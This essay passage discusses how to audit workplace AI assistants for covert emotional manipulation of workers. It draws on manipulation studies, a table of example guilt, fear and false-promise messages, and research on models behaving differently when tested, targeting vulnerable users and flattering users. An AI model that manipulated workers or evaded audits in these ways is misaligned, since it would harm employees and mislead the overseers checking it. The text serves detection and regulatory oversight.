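Employers have good arguments against some of these rules. In *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD accepts that algorithmic management software could raise productivity and make managers' decisions more consistent and objective. Some workers may also benefit. Dong and colleagues cite studies in which people worked harder under AI management because they valued its impartiality, particularly when they expected a human manager to be biased. A slow approval process could keep such workers under a biased manager for longer.

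Small firms also complain that a company with 12 employees can't easily keep wellbeing support separate from the person who manages performance, and may not know how its supplier's software chooses messages. It would be more reasonable to require the supplier to explain this, since it can write one explanation for all its customers.

Employers may also fear that giving workers a veto will harm the business, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it would. IZA World of Labor's *Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?* concludes that works councils can raise productivity only under specific conditions. Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* finds that giving workers a role in decisions has, if anything, slightly improved firms' performance. But the best evidence comes from arrangements that restrict employers fairly little, and there is hardly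 any causal evidence on powerful works councils.

These arguments support lighter procedures for low-risk software. An assistant that sorts files and sends everyone the same evening tally doesn't need months of negotiation. The full set of rules could apply only where software chooses messages for each worker or where its data can affect someone's pay or contract. Exempting low-risk software from the ban on false claims isn't justified by these arguments, because honest employers lose almost nothing under the ban, and those who would lose most are employers whose extra output depends on workers believing something untrue.

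## How could an audit find covert emotional steering?

A rule against choosing messages by a worker's mood protects the claims handler only if somebody can check that her employer follows it. She can't check it herself, because message D has the same words as B. Nobody seems to have published an audit of emotional steering in a workplace, so auditors would have to adapt methods from elsewhere. The closest method is in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, who tested it on the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro.

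The study measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model tries to manipulate, measured as the share of its responses with at least one manipulative cue. Efficacy is how far people change their beliefs or actions afterwards, compared with people who never talked to the AI. The distinction makes sense at work too, because a claims handler's union would want to know if an assistant pleaded with her every evening, even if she never processed an extra claim as a result.

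The researchers counted eight cues, which they chose with outside experts. The workplace examples here are invented.

| Cue | What counts | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel they are acting badly, including by not doing something | "Going home now isn't fair on the families who are waiting." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or making one up | "One slow week can finish you here." |
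| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision with a time limit or shortage | "Tonight is your last chance to impress anyone." |
| False promise | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to come | "Five more and your renewal is safe." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushing someone to follow a group's norms | "Everybody else stays until the queue is empty." |
| Othering and maligning | Giving another group bad traits or unfair blame | "The day shift always leaves its mess to you." |
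| Doubt about surroundings | Undermining trust in other people or institutions | "I wouldn't believe what the union says about targets." |
| Doubt about one's own perception | Making someone question their memory or judgement | "You had a break. You've just forgotten it." |

In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards. The others chatted with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly told to move them towards one option. In half of these chats, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues. In the other half, they didn't ask for such cues and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. Afterwards, people could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

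The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. The model used them in 30.3 per cent of its responses when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the aim. Using more of them achieved little. Among people who began on the other side of a policy question, 31 per cent switched after reading the cards, 46 per cent after talking to the model given only an aim, and 49 per cent after talking to the model told to manipulate. The last two figures are not clearly different.

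The results differed on the other topics. In the investment task, 49 per cent of people who already leaned the model's way moved much further in that direction when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 42 per cent when it was given only the aim and 17 per cent with cards. For supplements, the model given only the aim did worse than the cards.

People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more often in those where it blamed other groups or raised doubts about people's surroundings. These results don't show that guilt would be ineffective at work. The model may have resorted to guilt with people who were already resisting it, and the participants were strangers discussing a railway, so they had no colleagues to let down.

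None of the three topics was work, and no participant risked a job by disagreeing with Gemini. Results for one topic also didn't predict results for another, and people in India usually responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. A supplier therefore can't use a good score on health advice as evidence that its office assistant is safe. The method is more applicable to workplace audits than the results are, but its list of eight cues needs additions because it doesn't cover phrases such as "I'm proud of you." *DarkBench* (2025), a set of chatbot tests, covers some of what is missing by checking whether a chatbot fosters a sense of friendship or presents itself as a person.

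### What is the software trying to increase?

A workplace auditor could read the software's instructions and targets, count cues in its messages, test it on pairs of nearly identical workers, and switch off its emotional style at random to see what changes.

Auditors could most easily start with the documents. They would ask for the model's instructions, the number the software is set up to raise, the data it may use to choose a message, and the records of any trials of different wordings. If the number is closed claims and the data include contract end dates, the system has the target and the information needed to produce message D. The documents would also show whether the employer has followed its own rules, such as a ban on using workers' past responses to pressure.

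A case from outside the workplace shows why it matters what a system is optimized for. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that its combined changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The company's pre-launch review missed the problem. In hindsight, the new reward was written down somewhere, and a reviewer could have asked what else it would encourage.

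An incriminating document is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Gemini used cues in 8.8 per cent of its policy responses despite an instruction not to deceive, so an auditor who read only that instruction would have been reassured too soon. The documents may also not mention fear, because a learning loop can store it as unlabelled numbers. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably solve this. When Williams and colleagues let their retrained models reason privately, the reasoning was often distorted towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded.

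### How many messages would auditors have to read?

The next step is to take a random sample of messages from the logs and count the cues. A single rate means little without a comparison, so auditors might compare messages to temporary staff with messages to permanent staff. The number of messages they need from each group is roughly

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

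Here p₁ and p₂ are the true cue rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the rates are the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when it exists. If temporary staff get a cue in 5 per cent of their messages and permanent staff in 2 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 messages per group.

That figure assumes that every message is independent of the others, but messages to the same person tend to be alike. To allow for this, auditors multiply n by

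> 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of messages sampled from each worker and ρ measures how alike one worker's messages are, from 0 (no more than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). With 20 messages each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the auditors need about 1,150 messages from 58 workers in each group. If they took 100 messages from each worker instead, they would need about 3,500 messages from 35 workers. It is more efficient to read a few messages from many people.

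Targeting makes the problem far worse. An average cue rate of 5 per cent could mean that one worker in ten gets a cue in half her messages while the other nine get none, which would make ρ about 0.47. With 20 messages per worker and cues spread this unevenly in both groups, the auditors would need around 5,900 messages per group. They should therefore look at how cues are spread across workers as well as at the average, because message D would produce very high rates for a few workers.

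### Can a judge tell warmth from pressure?

A language model can grade 5,900 messages so that people don't have to read them all by hand. DeepMind's researchers tested such a judge before using it. It was right 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. It agreed with human labels only 57.3 per cent of the time on a harder set, made up largely of borderline messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

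The human labels may also have been at fault. When experts reviewed a small number of the hard cases, they agreed with the judge slightly more than chance would predict, and with the lay raters slightly less than chance would predict. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale and gave the same score to only six. Most warm messages at work are borderline, so one rater will see "We really need you tonight" as guilt-tripping and another as good manners.

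Even a good judge makes mistakes, which make rare cues harder to measure. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of real cues and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless messages. True rates of 5 and 2 per cent would then appear as 6.4 and 3.8 per cent, and the auditors would need about 1,080 messages per group instead of 590 to tell the groups apart, before allowing for clustering. About half of the flags in the low-rate group would be mistakes. The averages would still be usable. The judge in *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave clearly higher scores to conversations in which the AI had instructions to manipulate than to the controls. But a flag on a single message only justifies having a person read it, and can't by itself support a finding against the employer.

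A judge that sees only a message's text also can't tell whether the message is true. "Your team will have to cover for you if you log off now" is a useful warning if somebody will have to cover, but it is message C if nobody will. Auditors would have to give the judge the rota, the deadlines and the claims data. Otherwise it will flag honest warnings and miss politely worded lies.

Steering can also be spread over so many messages that no single one contains a cue. An assistant might tell the claims handler on Monday that it enjoys their evenings, on Thursday that the office felt quiet when she left early, and a week later that the two of them make a good team. A judge that grades one message at a time would pass all three. It would do better to grade a worker's whole month as one conversation. *CogManip* offers a possible scoring system, which rates a whole dialogue from 0 to 10 on each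 of 15 strategies. Another language model plays the human in these dialogues, though, and simulated people can give misleading results. When DeepMind's researchers replaced their participants with a model, the cue rate when the AI had no orders to manipulate rose from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent.

### One shift, two workers

Paired tests can separate D from B, which counting cues will never do. The auditors run the same shift twice through a copy of the whole system, keeping the files, tally and time of day the same and changing one thing about the worker. For example, she types "When do they decide on renewals?" in one run and asks about a form in the other, or her contract ends in 11 days in one run and in 11 months in the other. If the message, its wording or its timing changes, the software is responding to her insecurity.

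Software can vary its messages at random, so each version has to run many times. If the worried worker gets "I'm proud of you" in 40 per cent of runs and the other worker gets it in 10 per cent, about 30 runs of each will usually reveal the difference. This takes much less work than reading logs and doesn't expose anyone's private messages.

Auditors have to decide in advance which kinds of workers to simulate. Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to mistreat only the 2 per cent of simulated users who were easily influenced. At that rate, an auditor who picked 50 worker profiles at random would have a 36 per cent chance of including no easily influenced workers. The profiles should therefore include people who are frightened about their contracts, lonely, exhausted or in debt, and should show this through clues found in real logs, such as short replies and slow work in the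 afternoon.

The test also has to cover the program that selects messages, since a supplier could submit a perfectly behaved model on its own. If the test uses an invented worker with no history, a learning loop has no data about her and may treat her as an average person. A better test replays real shifts on a frozen copy of the system, with names removed and one detail changed.

Replaying real shifts also helps with software that behaves differently when someone is testing it. Language models sometimes recognise a test, and an imaginary claims handler with unrealistically tidy files makes that easier. A supplier could also build in a test mode, as Volkswagen did with the software that controlled its diesel engines' emissions. Auditors can check for both by comparing the cue rate in their tests with the rate in the logs for similar workers, and they shouldn't trust the tests if the rate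 there is much lower.

Training can unintentionally widen the gap between a model's safety test results and its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to the training mix, the models did better on safety tests, but their harmful behaviour fell only a little. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that an auditing agent reliably uncovered a planted habit of emotional bonding through ordinary chat, but the agent identified only 35.5 per cent of all planted behaviours this way.

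### Switching the style off

The other parts of the audit describe the software's behavior. To measure its effect on people, the auditors could turn off its emotional style on randomly chosen days, keep the information the same, and compare what happens. On some days the claims handler would read "Good work today. We've closed 42 claims, three short of the target, and I'd hate for us to miss it", and on others "42 claims closed, three short of the target".

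An experiment outside work shows that this is feasible on a large scale. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how relationship-seeking a model's behavior was by changing the numbers inside it as it processed text. They considered this more reliable than instructing the model to be friendly. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to versions ranging from cold to very warm for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, while another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

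At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and a month of using the AI brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health.

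The participants were chatting for a study, not handling claims at work. Still, the result suggests that an audit lasting one afternoon would exaggerate how much workers like a warm assistant and miss any attachment that builds up later. The study also shows that an audit needs to define "off". By Kirk and colleagues' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warmer than the unadjusted older model they used. If the insurer only deletes its instruction to be encouraging, the model will still be friendly by default, so fixed, plain messages would be a better comparison.

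The auditors should compare output, breaks, overtime and stress with the emotional style on and off. These measures need different amounts of data. Suppose overtime typically varies by 30 minutes from day to day, and the emotional style adds five minutes. Detecting that takes about 565 worker-days with the style on and as many with it off, or roughly eight weeks for a team of 30. Stress builds up more slowly and can carry over from one day to the next, so it makes more sense to keep each worker on one version for the whole trial. If stress scores vary by 20 points from person to person, finding a 5-point difference takes about 250 workers in each group. A small firm could measure overtime on its own but would have to pool its results with other firms to learn much about stress.

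Even when its messages are plainly worded, the software can time them to a worker's anxiety. The auditors could test for this by separately randomising the timing, so that the software chooses when to send messages on some days and the times are random on others. If people stay late mainly on the days when the software chooses, its timing is causing them to stay.

The worrying pattern would be more overtime, fewer breaks and higher stress when the style is on. Higher output alone wouldn't prove manipulation, since honest praise might have the same effect. If the style improved people's mood and changed nothing else, the insurer would have a good case for keeping it. Workers should know that a trial is running, though they needn't know which version they have on a given day. Telling them may slightly change how they behave, but the alternative is to experiment on them secretly.

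### Who gets to look?

The insurer and its supplier can run all four parts of the audit today, but they have the least reason to publish the results. The model's developer may see the messages but not the program that selects them. A German works council could make its agreement to the software depend on an audit. European data protection authorities can order an employer to hand over personal data and information about how it uses that data, though these authorities have many other things to investigate.

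Workers could do some of the counting themselves. In Britain and the EU, each worker can ask for a copy of their own data. If 60 temporary and 60 permanent employees each contributed 20 messages, that would be enough for the comparison above if clustering is mild. But the volunteers may be people who already feel badly treated, and the insurer could resist disclosing how the software chose the messages.

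The logs also contain workers' replies. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, higher than any other sign of attachment, and the warm versions raised it further. The claims handler may have told her assistant about her daughter's illness. An audit that passed her conversations to the personnel department would do more damage than many guilt messages. The auditors could run the judge on the insurer's own computers, let only totals leave the system, and keep managers from seeing individual results. Removing names helps, but the auditors can't delete everything that might identify someone, because they need contract dates and working hours to check whether the software targets people.

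An audit is also weaker if the insurer chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it next year, because the auditor then has a reason to classify "We really need you tonight" as merely polite. The insurer could still pay for the audit if a regulator or works council chose the auditor, and if the auditor had to publish its definitions before seeing the results.

### What New York's hiring audits suggest

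New York City requires audits of some workplace software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

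For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it has enough influence on the decision, and employers judge that for themselves, so an outsider can't tell whether a firm is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. A law on emotional steering would have the same problem if it applied only to software that "chooses messages for their emotional effect", because most insurers would say theirs chooses messages to be helpful.

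The published audits were often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 they could find, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. In 83 per cent of them, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Some used made-up applicants, and at least one of these took its scores from a random number generator. Employers could also use an audit based on pooled data from other firms, so a company's published report could contain little or nothing about its own hiring. Pooled data would be nearly useless for detecting emotional steering, because each employer sets its own target.

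One auditor stated whether tools had "passed". Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which it had failed a tool, even though some of these audits lacked data on most applicants. Employers may have chosen not to publish the failures. The law also doesn't set a pass mark, so an audit can report a large racial gap without anyone having to fix it.

Better rules could prevent some of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Null Compliance* adds that an employer's auditor typically can't get into the supplier's system. A law on steering would have to require suppliers to give auditors access to the selection program, and it would have to specify the cues, worker profiles and minimum sample for the audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend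 that employers submit audits to a central public register and keep old versions available, because some employers had replaced the previous year's report at the same web address.

Audit rules also need enforcement. New York State's Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published on the website of DCI, a firm that sells these audits, reports that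 the city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The city accepted most of the recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

Waiting for complaints is a particularly bad way to enforce a rule against covert steering. A rejected job applicant at least knows that she didn't get the job, but the claims handler would see only a friendly message that looks exactly like the one her neighbour got. Inspectors would therefore have to choose workplaces themselves and run the paired tests there.
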